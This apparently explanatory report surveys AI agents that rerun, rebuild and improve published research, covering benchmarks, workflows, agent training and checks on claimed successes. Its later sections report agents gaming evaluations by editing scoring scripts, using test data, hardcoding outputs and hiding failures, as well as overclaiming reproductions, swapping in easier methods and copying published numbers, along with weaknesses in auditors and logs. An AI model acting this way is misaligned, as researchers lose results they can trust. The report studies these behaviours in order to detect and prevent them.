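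Released code can also be wrong. The small language model mentioned above was a test of LayerNorm Scaling, a method for stabilising deep networks. In the public code, one line converted the name of the chosen method to lower case, and a later line looked for it in capitals. The two never matched, so the code never applied the method, and an agent that ran the script unchanged could have used its whole budget without testing it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash noticed the error by comparing the public code with an earlier copy in the paper's supplement. Before using any GPU time for training, it fixed the mismatch and confirmed that the method now changed the model's output. Its result was within 4% of the published one.

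### Different tasks have different limits

The main obstacles to reruns are software problems and choosing the right materials. In RECLAIM, agents given complete releases measured the wrong model, dataset or settings in 18 of 136 runs, compared with 9 of 132 when they had to train the model themselves. Extra GPU time does little to solve either problem.

When the weights are missing, the agent can usually identify the right experiment but may not reproduce the published number. In 37 of 132 such runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but its result fell outside the tolerance, compared with 24 of 136 runs with complete releases. Extra compute would help here if agents used it to repeat runs with different seeds, which would show whether a miss was within normal variation.

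Reimplementations are limited mostly by how accurately the agents rebuild the method. Of the 132 attempts without released code, 62 ended with an unchecked rebuild or a different experiment, and ten never launched an experiment. The agents often didn't compare their baseline with the paper's, although they had enough compute left to do so.

In improvement tasks, the agent starts with working code and data, so its success depends more on finding a good idea. Time matters if the agent finds that idea late, as it did on the 2,000-bus grid. Once the agent runs out of ideas, extra hours mainly give it more chances to overfit the validation data.

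Compute is the limiting factor when even the original code can't finish within the budget. RFdiffusion3 is the only clear example among these tests, but many of the largest scientific models, such as weather models, would probably exceed the budget too.

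## What better tools, workflows and training change

An agent's score depends on its model, harness, instructions and training. To separate their effects, researchers have to test agents on the same papers and change one part of the system at a time.

On CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun published code, the same model's score varied with the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks on the original Hard version in the CORE-Agent harness, according to the leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, and 78% in Claude Code, according to the page *Claude Code*. With an updated Claude Code harness and corrected grading, the model then scored high enough for the post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* to declare the benchmark finished. Faulty tasks had probably exaggerated the gap between the harnesses, since Nadgir and colleagues found that the same model solved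 82% of the corrected version in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code.

No single harness worked best for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in CORE-Agent, but solved 92% of the corrected tasks in Claude Code and 82% in OpenCode. Moving GPT-5.4 from CORE-Agent to Codex CLI added 44 points, while upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 within Codex CLI added only 10. Letting GPT-5.4 run several helper agents at once made no clear difference.

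The harness also appears to affect results in tests outside this field. *Mingbird* (2026) cites one study in which changing the harness shifted a single model's score by up to 28 points, and another in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses.

### From paper to code, step by step

A reimplementation can involve dozens of files that have to work together, so it needs more planning than a rerun. Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Code*, introduced PaperCoder, a system that divides the work among several language-model agents. Later systems kept its basic sequence and extended it to five steps. For the Burgers network described earlier, they would look roughly like this:

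1. Plan the repository. The system lists the experiments, then decides which files to write and in what order. It might plan one file each for the training points, the network, the loss, the training loop and the evaluation. Settings such as the 10,000 collocation points go into a configuration file.
2. Extract the details. For each file, the system notes the inputs, the outputs and the relevant parts of the paper. The loss file needs the formula for f and the derivatives in it.
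3. Write the modules, starting with those that others depend on.
4. Run the code.
5. Use the error messages to repair it, then run it again.

PaperCoder covers the first three steps. Seo and colleagues added its parts one at a time and had a language model score the resulting code against the original from 1 to 5. The full system raised the score from 3.28 to 3.72. Designing the files without deciding their order lowered the score, because the agent mixed up which files depended on which.

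*DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, December 2025) covers all five steps and aims to keep the paper and earlier code from filling the model's context window. One agent extracts the paper's overall structure, another extracts its equations and settings, and a third combines them into a blueprint. After writing each file, the system clears the context and keeps only a summary of what the file does and how other files can use it. For the loss file, for example, the summary would record the function's inputs and outputs. On three of five test papers, the system scored between 33% and 43% when it simply dropped the oldest messages, and between 70% and 92% when it used these summaries. Scores on the other two papers rose by about 10 points each.

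A blueprint can become outdated as the code develops. *DeepRepro* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this by planning again before each round of work. It looks at which files exist, what they do and which errors have appeared, then picks a few related files to write or repair. Its more thorough mode also adds instructions and checks for each of these files.

### Large gains, mostly on code that nobody ran

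All three systems score much higher than general-purpose agents on PaperBench papers. The table compares PaperCoder with the better of PaperBench's two plain harnesses. The DeepRepro comparison gives DeepRepro's lead over each rival, so the rivals' scores can be calculated from those leads.

| Workflow | Papers | Model in the workflow | General-purpose agent | Workflow | What the judge graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
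| PaperCoder | 20 | o3-mini | 16.4% | 45.1% | Code only |
| PaperCoder | 20 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 51.1% | Code only |
| PaperCoder | 10 | o3-mini | 11.2% | 28.5% | Code, execution and results |
| DeepCode | 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% (Claude Code) | 85.4% | Code only |
| DeepRepro | 5 | GPT-5.4 | 61.0% (Codex), 66.5% (Cursor) | 84.2% | Code only |

The DeepCode row is the cleanest evidence that an elaborate workflow helps, because DeepCode and Claude Code used the same model. Cursor, another commercial coding tool, also used that model and scored 58.4%. But the judge scored the code only by reading it. Although DeepCode runs and repairs its programs as it works, nobody ran the finished repositories to check whether they reproduced the published results.

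One of the five papers studies why physics-informed networks are hard to train. DeepCode scored 94.7% on it, compared with 72.3% for Claude Code. This score is weak evidence of a reproduction, because a physics-informed network can miss its published error by a large factor even when it is implemented correctly. The rubric also checks for every component, which suits a system that works from a blueprint listing them all.

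The claim that DeepCode beats human experts also rests on scores that leave out execution and results. On three papers, DeepCode averaged 75.9%, while the best human attempts averaged 72.4%. When PaperBench included execution and results, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%.

PaperCoder kept its lead when the grading included results, though its score was much lower. Seo and colleagues allowed automatic debugging in that test if the code crashed. Separately, they debugged five repositories by hand and had to change only 0.81% of the lines to make them run. Four of the five then at least partly reproduced their papers' results. Many of the remaining errors were in data processing, which papers often describe poorly.

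DeepRepro leads DeepCode by 1.3 points on the five papers. That is smaller than the gap between the two studies' scores for DeepCode, and the studies used different judges. Replanning in detail added 2.15 points when GPT-5.4 did all the work. It added 3.6 points when the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the code, but GPT-5.4 still wrote the plans, so some of that gain may come from the stronger planner.

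### Borrowing details from related papers

A workflow that organises a paper's contents can't recover details the paper leaves out. Human researchers often fill such gaps by looking at the code of earlier papers. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (October 2025) automates this with an "executable knowledge graph", a library that links techniques to working code.

To build the library, a language model identifies the main techniques in the target paper, finds about ten related papers, and discards any without an official repository. The blacklist of the target papers' own code still applies. For each technique, the model extracts the relevant code, rewrites it as a small module with a test, and debugs it until the test runs. It removes techniques for which it found no code. An agent reimplementing the target paper can then look up a technique and get an explanation and a working example.

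With o3-mini, the library raised PaperCoder's average score on five papers from 42.3% to 53.2%. Plain agents gained about 7 points with the same model. These scores also come from a judge reading code, and each is the best of three attempts, so a typical attempt would score lower.

The gains varied by paper. A plain agent with o3-mini improved by 24 points on a paper about how training makes a language model less toxic, but did not improve on one about reinforcement learning. Example code that a model had rewritten but not checked for relevance could also mislead the agent, because the code looked right but implemented something else.

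Stronger models seem to benefit less from reference material. DeepCode's retrieval system improved scores by up to 70% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but hardly at all with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In DeepRepro, which used GPT-5.4, reference code added 0.06 points. The newer models were probably already trained on many of the standard techniques.

Those two tests graded only the code. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the code and found a substantial benefit from their system, PaperRepro, which draws on the code of cited papers, its own failed runs and practices common to groups of similar papers. Across 40 papers, PaperRepro's results with Claude Opus 4.5 differed from those of the official code by 10% on average, a 25% improvement over the strongest competing system using the same model. A missing preprocessing step can change a result without making the code look wrong,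 which may be why the benefit appeared when the code was run.

PaperRepro also compares its result with the published one and revises the code when they differ. This is a good way to find mistakes, but an agent could adjust its choices until it gets the expected number, as one did in the AutoMat alloy task.

### Training an agent to replicate figures

The systems above change the instructions and leave the model unchanged. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues instead trained a model called Faraday to direct a coding agent, and kept the harness simple, with five basic tools.

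The Replica task collection contains 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has to produce that figure from real experiments. It has an hour, internet access and a seventh of an H200 GPU. If the original experiment is too large, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can, so a high score doesn't mean that it matched the paper's numbers.

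The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers. The 68 test tasks come from papers that apply machine learning to science, so they are closer to this report's subject. They include weather forecasting, models of interatomic forces and Part I of Raissi and colleagues' work on physics-informed networks.

Writing a rubric by hand took weeks per paper for PaperBench, which would be impractical for training at this scale. Here, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. The rubrics cover five things: how closely the new figure resembles the original, whether it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment implements the method, how well the agent used its time and compute, and whether it acted honestly. GPT-5.5, which could see the original figure, then judged each attempt. It had ten minutes to inspect the agent's files and records and rerun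 code if necessary. The final score, from 0 to 1, was the average over the five areas.

Faraday is a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It plans the experiments and evaluates the results but delegates the programming to Codex. Codex ran the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini for most of the training and GPT-5.5 near the end.

Training used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it leads to a higher score. The model made eight attempts at each task. The "advantage" of attempt i is its score r minus the average of the other seven:

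Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other seven scores) / 7

An attempt that scores 0.7 when the others average 0.5 has an advantage of 0.2. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

But an hour-long attempt contains both good and bad choices, so the judge also gave each turn k a weight uₖ, and training used uₖAᵢ for that turn. The weights redistributed the credit without changing the total. When Falck and colleagues removed the weights late in training, the model's performance collapsed after about 50 steps.

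### What the training improved

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, running each agent eight times per task. Faraday outscored both on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. It had trained on the machine learning tasks, so the science result is a better guide to how it performs on new tasks. On the science tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

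The gain came from training, not from adding a small model to manage Codex. Before training, Qwen3.6-27B had the same harness and the same access to Codex, but it scored below all the other agents, including Codex working alone.

Better instructions didn't close the gap either. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 read GPT-5.5's attempts and the judge's feedback, then rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt. The final prompt specifically warned against stopping early, misreading constants and replacing the real method with a shortcut, but it barely changed the average score. According to the prompt, agents most often ignored the rule to use the full hour, and some submitted with more than 40 minutes left.

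Falck and colleagues also read the attempts in which Faraday had its largest leads. In one, the task was to train a recurrent network, which processes sequences, to produce precisely timed signals. Training failed at first for both Faraday and GPT-5.5. Codex proposed setting the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5, working alone, used special starting weights and extra training objectives to push the network towards the desired behaviour, then selected a saved version that showed the right result.

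Another task was to show that a model of atomic forces improves with more training data. Faraday ran each dataset size five times, while the best GPT-5.5 attempt ran each size once. Faraday also tested the model at a higher temperature than the model was trained on, as in the paper. GPT-5.5 labelled its plot as if it had done the same, but its data generator had no temperature setting.

Earlier studies found these behaviours missing, but these examples come from the most favourable cases. Averaged over the training tasks, Faraday led in the thoroughness of its experiments, its support for the paper's claim and its figures' resemblance to the originals, but it only matched Claude on scientific integrity and faithfulness to the method. The averages therefore don't show that it is generally more honest or faithful than the best existing agents.

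### Learning to reproduce or to please the judge

The same kind of GPT-5.5 judge scored Faraday's work during training and in the final comparison, so Faraday could have learned to do better research or just to produce whatever GPT-5.5 rewards. Hiding the rubrics from Faraday made it less likely to learn only the judge's criteria, but over hundreds of training steps a model can learn what a judge rewards without seeing its instructions.

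Falck and colleagues checked this with two human studies. The participants, who had a PhD or were working towards one, ranked attempts without knowing which agent had made them.

The first study tested the rubric-based judge on ten tasks where it disagreed with a simpler judge. People sided with the rubric-based judge on 63% of the disputed pairs. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time (p = 0.109), so the study doesn't establish that the rubrics bring the judge closer to human opinion.

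The second study used only attempts where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than either rival. People also put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with a third expected by chance. This is good evidence that Faraday's clearest wins aren't just quirks of the judge. But the study left out most of the test set, and Falck and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average. The judge's scores are therefore still the only evidence for the 6% and 8% leads.

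Faraday also beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 imaginary tasks, which Claude Opus 4.8 created by rewriting ten papers, but this result is harder to interpret. Half of the tasks kept the original claim but used different data, and the other half changed the claim, usually to its opposite. In one of the changed claims, a physics-informed network fails when it covers the time interval in a single large step, although Raissi and colleagues had shown that it works. An experiment run and reported honestly should contradict the altered figure, so a judge that rewards resemblance to that figure could give a lower score to the agent that did better science. Falck and colleagues did not validate the judge on these tasks.

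### Do elaborate workflows still help?

On ordinary programming problems, the harness seems to matter less for stronger models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores of 23% to 39% for GPT-4o across several harnesses, 34% to 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 73% to 78% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. These scores come from separate sources and partly different harnesses, so they are weak evidence at best that the range narrows. A poorly matched harness can still greatly lower a strong model's score, as GPT-5.4's 44-point gap on CORE-Bench shows.

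Specialised workflows were still much better than Codex and Cursor at rebuilding papers in DeepRepro's 2026 comparison, but adding more structure to a good workflow now improves results little. *ReproAgent* (2026), another system from August, scored 73.7% on all 20 PaperBench papers with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while DeepCode had scored 73.5% with the same model eight months earlier. Both scores again come from grading the code without running it.

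Strong models can't yet reliably design their own harnesses. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Claude Fable 5 revised a research harness after receiving the logs of its failures, but it made broad changes based on a single run and missed the basic problems.

Theory also gives a reason to expect some workflows to remain useful. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model can be capable of every step in a procedure but unable to complete the whole procedure without external structure. The result doesn't show which procedures a reproduction needs.

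The parts of a workflow that supply standard techniques are probably becoming less useful, since stronger models already know them. The parts that keep track of a large repository and check results against the paper seem more likely to stay useful. The evidence is weaker than the scores suggest, because Hans and Bilionis did not compare against a plain prompt, and AGENT4SCI's skills helped Claude Opus 4.6 much more consistently than GPT-5.4.

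A detailed workflow also changes what a test measures. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) points out that a heavily guided agent shows it can carry out a method, while an open task requires the agent to find one. Heavy guidance is legitimate in a reproduction, where the paper already provides the method, as long as the workflow and the model are both reported with the score.

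## Whether a reported success can be trusted

A reported success can be false even if every number in the report came from a real calculation. The agent may have tuned its model on the test data, run a different experiment from the paper's or remembered the answer. Each problem needs its own check:

| How the success is false | A check that can catch it |
|---|---|
| The agent used the test data, or scored itself on an easy part of it | Keep the test data away from the agent and have someone else do the scoring |
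| The agent changed the metric or typed in the answer | Score with the evaluators' own program and read the agent's code |
| The agent ran a different experiment | Compare what it ran with what the paper describes |
| The agent misjudged its own result | Trace the reported number back to the command that produced it |
| The result was a lucky draw | Run the code again with new seeds |
| The agent adjusted its choices until it got the published number | Hide that number, or test a quantity the paper doesn't report |
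| The agent remembered the code or the result | Use papers newer than the model, or change the problem |

### Gaming the score

Before the main AGENT4SCI experiments, in which agents tried to beat published scientific models, Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot study using the original materials as released. The agent got the paper, the repository, a task description and the data, then tried to improve the reported score. On 5 of the 12 tasks, it gamed the evaluation severely. Zhong and colleagues describe four types of gaming:

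- Selective reporting: the agent scored its model on a favourable part of the test set and presented that as the main result.
- Test-set contamination: it used information from the test set to choose a model or its settings, for example by studying the test cases it got wrong.
- Metric manipulation: it edited the scoring script, invented its own way of scoring or declared the official metric incorrect.
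- Direct hardcoding: it wrote the final outputs into the code or copied predictions from an earlier run. This type also includes hiding a failure by claiming that the real saved models had disappeared by accident.

An agent can do some of this without intending to cheat. Scientific repositories often lack a fixed data split, a clear definition of the metric or a complete scoring script, so the agent has to make choices that affect its own score. People make similar mistakes. The original CarbonGlobe researchers, for example, used test data to choose their final model.

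For the main experiments, Zhong and colleagues divided the work among three agents. The first improved the model in a container (an isolated software environment) without the test data. The second scored the saved model on the test data in another container, which shared no files with the first. The third audited the run by reading both agents' logs in full and checking anything suspicious against the code. It flagged none of the 80 main runs.

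This doesn't show that the agents became more honest, because an agent can't tune its model to test data it doesn't have, and editing its own copy of the scoring script doesn't change the final score. Zhong and colleagues also repaired the repositories before the main runs, so a comparison with the pilot can't isolate the effect of separating the agents. Still, removing the opportunity to cheat is probably a safer way to get a trustworthy score than telling the agent not to cheat.

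Separate scoring catches honest mistakes too, such as the gap between GPT-5.4's validation and test scores in the three-day forest forecasting run.

### Testing the auditor

The reliability of a clean audit depends on the auditor's judgment. The default auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the four agents under test, so Zhong and colleagues checked its judgment in three ways.

Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each audited the same 40 runs, half of the total, and all 120 verdicts were "clean". The three auditors also checked the five pilot runs with known gaming. Each flagged all five, and people who read the 15 reports agreed with the findings. People also inspected 15 audit reports from the main experiments and agreed with every verdict.

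The test on known gaming is the most informative. An auditor that called every run clean would have agreed with the others on the 40 main runs, and if those runs really were clean, people would have agreed with it too. But five cases are not many. An auditor that misses 45% of gaming would still catch all five about one time in 20:

0.55⁵ = 0.05

The five cases were also fairly blatant. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out subtler problems, such as an agent rationalizing a convenient interpretation of the task.

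The setup leaves two other gaps. The agent copies its own log into the folder that the auditor reads, so an edited log could mislead the auditor. The benchmark data are also public, so an agent with internet access might be able to download the test set. The instructions prohibit this, but the auditor would have to notice a violation in the log.

### What agents claim about their own runs

In the RECLAIM benchmark, each agent ended its run by stating whether it had reproduced the paper's result. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't use these statements for grading, but they compared the totals with those of their auditor, Claude Sonnet 5:

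| Agent | Reproductions claimed | Reproductions confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together | 66 | 36 |
| All four | 128 | 73 |

Salunkhe and colleagues don't say how many of the claimed runs were also confirmed, but their totals show that at least 63 of the 128 claims, or about half, were unconfirmed. At least 33 of these came from MiniMax-M2.7 and at least 30 from Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 combined.

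DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead underreported its successes, with at least eight confirmed reproductions that it hadn't claimed. Some of these may come from runs without a readable self-assessment, since the agents gave one in only 359 of the 396 runs that started.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranks above MiniMax-M2.7 in the audit, but well below it by the agents' own claims. Discounting all claims by the same amount wouldn't correct this, because the agents' errors differ so much.

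### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Few of the false successes in RECLAIM came from simply copying a number. In three cases that Salunkhe and colleagues describe in detail, the agent computed a real result but didn't test the paper's claim.

The first paper presents a neural network that plans short routes through thousands of cities. The target was an "optimality gap" of 3.25%, meaning routes 3.25% longer than the best ones, with an option called MVDF switched off. The released program had a bug that made any text after the option's name switch it on, even the word "False". Qwen3.6-27B got a gap of 2.86% both with the option on and with it supposedly off, and correctly traced the identical results to the bug.

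In the next round, however, the agent wrote that it was running the version without MVDF, and it later reported the result as reproduced. The paper's 2.86% figure is for the version with MVDF, so the agent had reproduced a different row of the table. The auditor noticed this and graded the run as partial.

The second paper's method speeds up a language model by replacing some of its attention blocks, which relate words to one another, with a simpler calculation fitted to imitate them. MiniMax-M2.7 tried this method but didn't reach the target of a 1.2-fold speedup, so it made the blocks return zeros. This is faster but discards the information the blocks were supposed to provide. The agent admitted in its report that it had skipped the fitted calculation. The auditor disqualified the run.

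The third paper describes a way to train a compressed image classifier, and the target accuracy was 79.01%. Muse Spark 1.2 implemented the paper's update rule literally and got about 12% after two passes through the data, barely better than guessing among ten classes. It then used a standard optimiser, reached 89.26% and reported that it had beaten the target by more than ten points. The auditor disqualified this run as well, because the agent had used essentially the method the paper argues against.

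Checking only that a program produced the number would have missed all three errors. To find them, the auditor had to compare the code that ran with the experiment the paper reported. If the task had been only to maximise speed or accuracy, the last two runs would have looked successful.

When the auditor found a serious breach, such as a result from a substituted method, the grading software automatically set the score to zero. This happened in 53 runs. The rule prevents a lenient auditor from giving partial credit for a breach it has found, but it doesn't catch breaches the auditor overlooks.

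### How often the judge agrees with people

Three people graded the 396 runs that started, with one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. Salunkhe and colleagues report their agreement with the auditor as an F1 score, which combines two proportions:

precision = runs that both called reproduced / runs that the auditor called reproduced
recall = runs that both called reproduced / runs that the person called reproduced
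F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The auditor's F1 score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. If people had also confirmed 73 reproductions, this score would mean that both had confirmed about 60 of the same ones, while the auditor alone had confirmed about 13 and people alone another 13.

F1 doesn't show whether the auditor was too generous or too strict. The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions, and its score of 0.82 would fit people confirming as few as 51 or as many as 105. Salunkhe and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so readers can't tell which way to adjust the reproduction rates. Only one person graded each run, so we also don't know how often people would have disagreed.

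PaperBench's judge had an F1 of 0.83 against human graders on individual rubric items. The average rubric has more than 400 items, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out in a paper's score. RECLAIM's figure is almost equal, but one wrong verdict in RECLAIM changes the outcome for a whole paper, so the result for any one paper is less certain than in PaperBench.

The risk is greater if developers train an agent against the judge that later scores it, as happened with Faraday, because the agent can learn what the judge rewards.

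### What a judge misses if it doesn't rerun the experiment

RECLAIM's auditor can inspect files, write its own scoring scripts and recalculate a metric from saved outputs, but it never reruns the training or evaluation. If the saved predictions are genuine, recalculating the score catches an arithmetic error or a false summary, but it can't show that the agent's code would produce those predictions again.

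One reason to doubt a reported success is that it may have been luck. Under RECLAIM's rubric, a result from a single run without a fixed seed can score 9 out of 10 if it falls within the tolerance. A second run might fall outside the tolerance, given how much the Burgers results varied between replications in Hans and Bilionis's study.

The records could also be wrong. RECLAIM's agents could edit the folder that held the command log and run record, and Salunkhe and colleagues had no check that would detect such an edit. They told the auditor to treat everything in the folder as an unverified claim and trace each number to the command that produced it. This helps catch careless misreporting, but a consistent set of altered files might still pass.

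Rerunning the code from a clean start, as PaperBench and PaperBenchX do, addresses both problems. It also exposes code that only worked because of a leftover file or an unrecorded manual fix. But it doesn't replace reading the code, because a program that prints a stored answer will print it again, and the code that produced MiniMax-M2.7's zeros would have run just as fast the second time.

Rerunning everything in RECLAIM would be expensive. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun only the 73 confirmed successes, each with a new seed. This would show how many succeed again, but it wouldn't find successes that the auditor had wrongly rejected.

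Neither kind of check helps much if the standard itself is too loose, as it can be when agents choose their own acceptance rules.

### Pressure towards the published answer

An agent can use the published result to find its mistakes, but also to see which answer will look like a success. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, June 2026) measured this effect with 221 tasks from 54 papers. The agents had to rerun the original code from each paper and answer questions about the results. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to say so.

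The researchers tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex under three conditions. First, the agents got only the code and data, with the authors' names and other identifying details removed. Then they also got the paper. In the third condition, they got the paper and a prompt to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

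| What the agent got | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90% |
| Code, data, paper and prompt to match | 94.1% | 70% | 74.1% | 60% |

On the impossible tasks, the agents often gave a number from the paper as their answer. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute much of this to the prompt, but for Claude Code the paper alone was enough to cause it. Its correct answers fell from 30 out of 30 to 19 when it got the paper, and stayed about the same, at 21, when the prompt was added. Codex went from 30 to 27 with the paper and to 18 with the prompt, so the prompt seems to have mattered more there. These differences are rough because there were only ten distinct tasks.

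The prompt also reduced how often Codex failed to produce an answer. It failed on 17.8% of tasks when it had only the code and data, 12.2% when it also had the paper, and 0.5% with the prompt. Pressure to match the paper apparently made it keep working when the code broke. But some of its higher score could come from copying. On the tasks that were possible, the published result was usually the correct answer, so a copied number would score the same as a computed one.

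Alizadeh and colleagues also warn that an agent might keep changing an analysis until it gives the published effect. This risk is serious, but their test measures it only weakly, because an agent has no reason to search for the published result when the code already gives it. The AutoMat agent that picked its test samples to fit the published accuracy is a more direct example.

One remedy is to hide the published results from the agent, as the AutoExperiment benchmark and Kohler and colleagues' social science study did. RECLAIM instead gives the agent the target number. But hiding every number would keep agents from checking their work against the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues report that successful agents that rebuilt part of a method checked it against a figure in the paper before spending compute on it. A benchmark could show the agent the baseline's result and hide only the target. It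 could also include some impossible tasks, which cost little to run and show whether an agent will admit that it has no answer.

### Remembering instead of reproducing

An agent may also succeed because its model was trained on the paper's code or results, a problem known as contamination. Alizadeh and colleagues looked for this in three ways.

The researchers first compared the agents' scores on papers published before and after each model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Claude Code answered 93.3% of the tasks correctly for older papers and 96.2% for newer ones, while Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%. If memory had contributed much, both agents should have done better on the older papers. The result was similar when they used preprint dates, which can be much earlier than publication dates.

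When asked to identify each paper from its anonymised code and data, Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 11.1% of the papers, and Codex did so for none. This is weaker evidence, because a model can memorise code without being able to name the paper it came from.

The third test used 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench. With titles and authors visible, Claude Code and Codex both answered every task correctly. Without this information, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the original scores partly reflect retrieval of known answers. That fits the results for Claude Code, whose new failures were mostly wrong answers. Codex's drop is harder to interpret because it produced no answer on 16.7% of tasks. Removing the information may have made some of the code harder to run.

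In these tests, the agent reruns code it already has. Memorization could matter more in a reimplementation, because a model that has memorized the original code can fill in details that the paper leaves out. Famous papers with public code are therefore weak tests. An agent that rebuilds the Burgers network, for example, may be recalling a solution rather than working one out from the paper. The ReproBAIT judge found possible signs of recall far more often for ProteinMPNN, which is public, than for a private tool.

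Recalling the original program would be acceptable to someone who just wants working code. It is a problem if the aim is to predict how an agent will do on a new paper or to check a result independently. An agent that remembers the program may also repeat its bugs.

Using recent papers reduces the risk of memorization only if they are newer than the model's training data. RECLAIM uses papers from 2025, but all four models came out after them and may have trained on the released code. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that a remembered fix would count as a reproduction. They designed the benchmark to be rebuilt each year from new conference papers, which should help if they test models soon after the papers appear.

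If a paper's code was never released, the model can't have memorised it, although it may have seen the results or someone else's implementation. RECLAIM's 13 successes on such papers are therefore better evidence that the model rebuilt the method than its successes on papers with released code. The lower success rate on papers without code doesn't measure contamination, however, because writing the code is also harder than running it.

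Altering the problem could more directly show whether an agent understands a method or has memorised it. In the Burgers example, an evaluator could double the viscosity and compute a new reference solution with a conventional solver. A memorised solution would be wrong, but memorised code would still work after a change to one constant. A harder version could add a second unknown quantity and an equation linking it to the first, so that the agent would have to change the network's output and its training objective.

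The evaluators would need a verified answer to the altered problem before the test. Otherwise they could reward agents for agreeing with a false claim, which was a risk with the rewritten papers used to test Faraday.

In improvement tasks, the agent's language model may have been trained on descriptions of better methods published after the baseline. Seven of AGENT4SCI's 20 benchmarks date from 2023 or 2024, while the agents ran on language models from 2026. Using a later method still produces a better scientific model, and hidden test data can confirm the gain. But such a gain is weaker evidence that the agent could improve on a method when nobody has yet published a better one.

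## Large reproduction campaigns

Most papers in the earlier tests had been screened for working code, public data or an affordable experiment. In 2026, several groups instead had agents try to reproduce papers from whole conferences and journals. This approach gives a better view of ordinary papers, but nobody knows beforehand which results are correct.

### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

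For 19 days in July and August 2026, anyone with a coding agent could pick a paper accepted at that year's ICML and try to reproduce it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a preprint site, organised the campaign. Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required an agent to test the paper's main claims one by one and publish a logbook of its commands, code and results. Agents had to attempt a reproduction even for papers without released code.

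Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face gives the totals in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. The 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, and an automated judge gave a verdict on each claim. The categories below overlap:

| Outcome | Share of the 2,226 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
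| Conflicting results from independent teams | 11% (242 papers) |

For comparison, the long-running Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers this year, though it also asks for new insights.

About half of the papers ended without a verified claim, but this doesn't mean that their results were wrong. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing artifacts and small-scale tests. One logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, reports a very small test for PipeSD, a system that splits the work of running a language model between the cloud and local machines. The participant gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten maths problems through Anthropic's API, which doesn't test anything specific to PipeSD, and expected four points for it.

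Participants had little compute unless they paid for it themselves. Hugging Face offered $20 in GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants, according to its announcement, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), and had allocated all of it within two days. At the $2 per H100-hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assumed for RECLAIM, $20 buys ten hours for all the papers a participant tries. Participants could add their own money, so the challenge had no fixed budget, and its 12% can't be read as the success rate of any particular agent.

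The totals also cover the whole conference. The *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2026) include papers on physics-informed networks, so the pool of papers included scientific machine learning, but results in that field may have been better or worse than in the rest.

### When two agents reach opposite verdicts

The rules published by Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, and one for a toy-scale reproduction. Scoring full reproductions and falsifications equally was a good choice, because it gave participants no reason to favour the published answer. But the ranking used total points, which rewarded speed. ProCreations, in second place, had 352 scored logbooks, almost 19 per day of the challenge.

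An unnamed commenter who recounted the scores for ProCreations found that the same model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook. It had still marked 405 claims across 240 papers as both verified and falsified.

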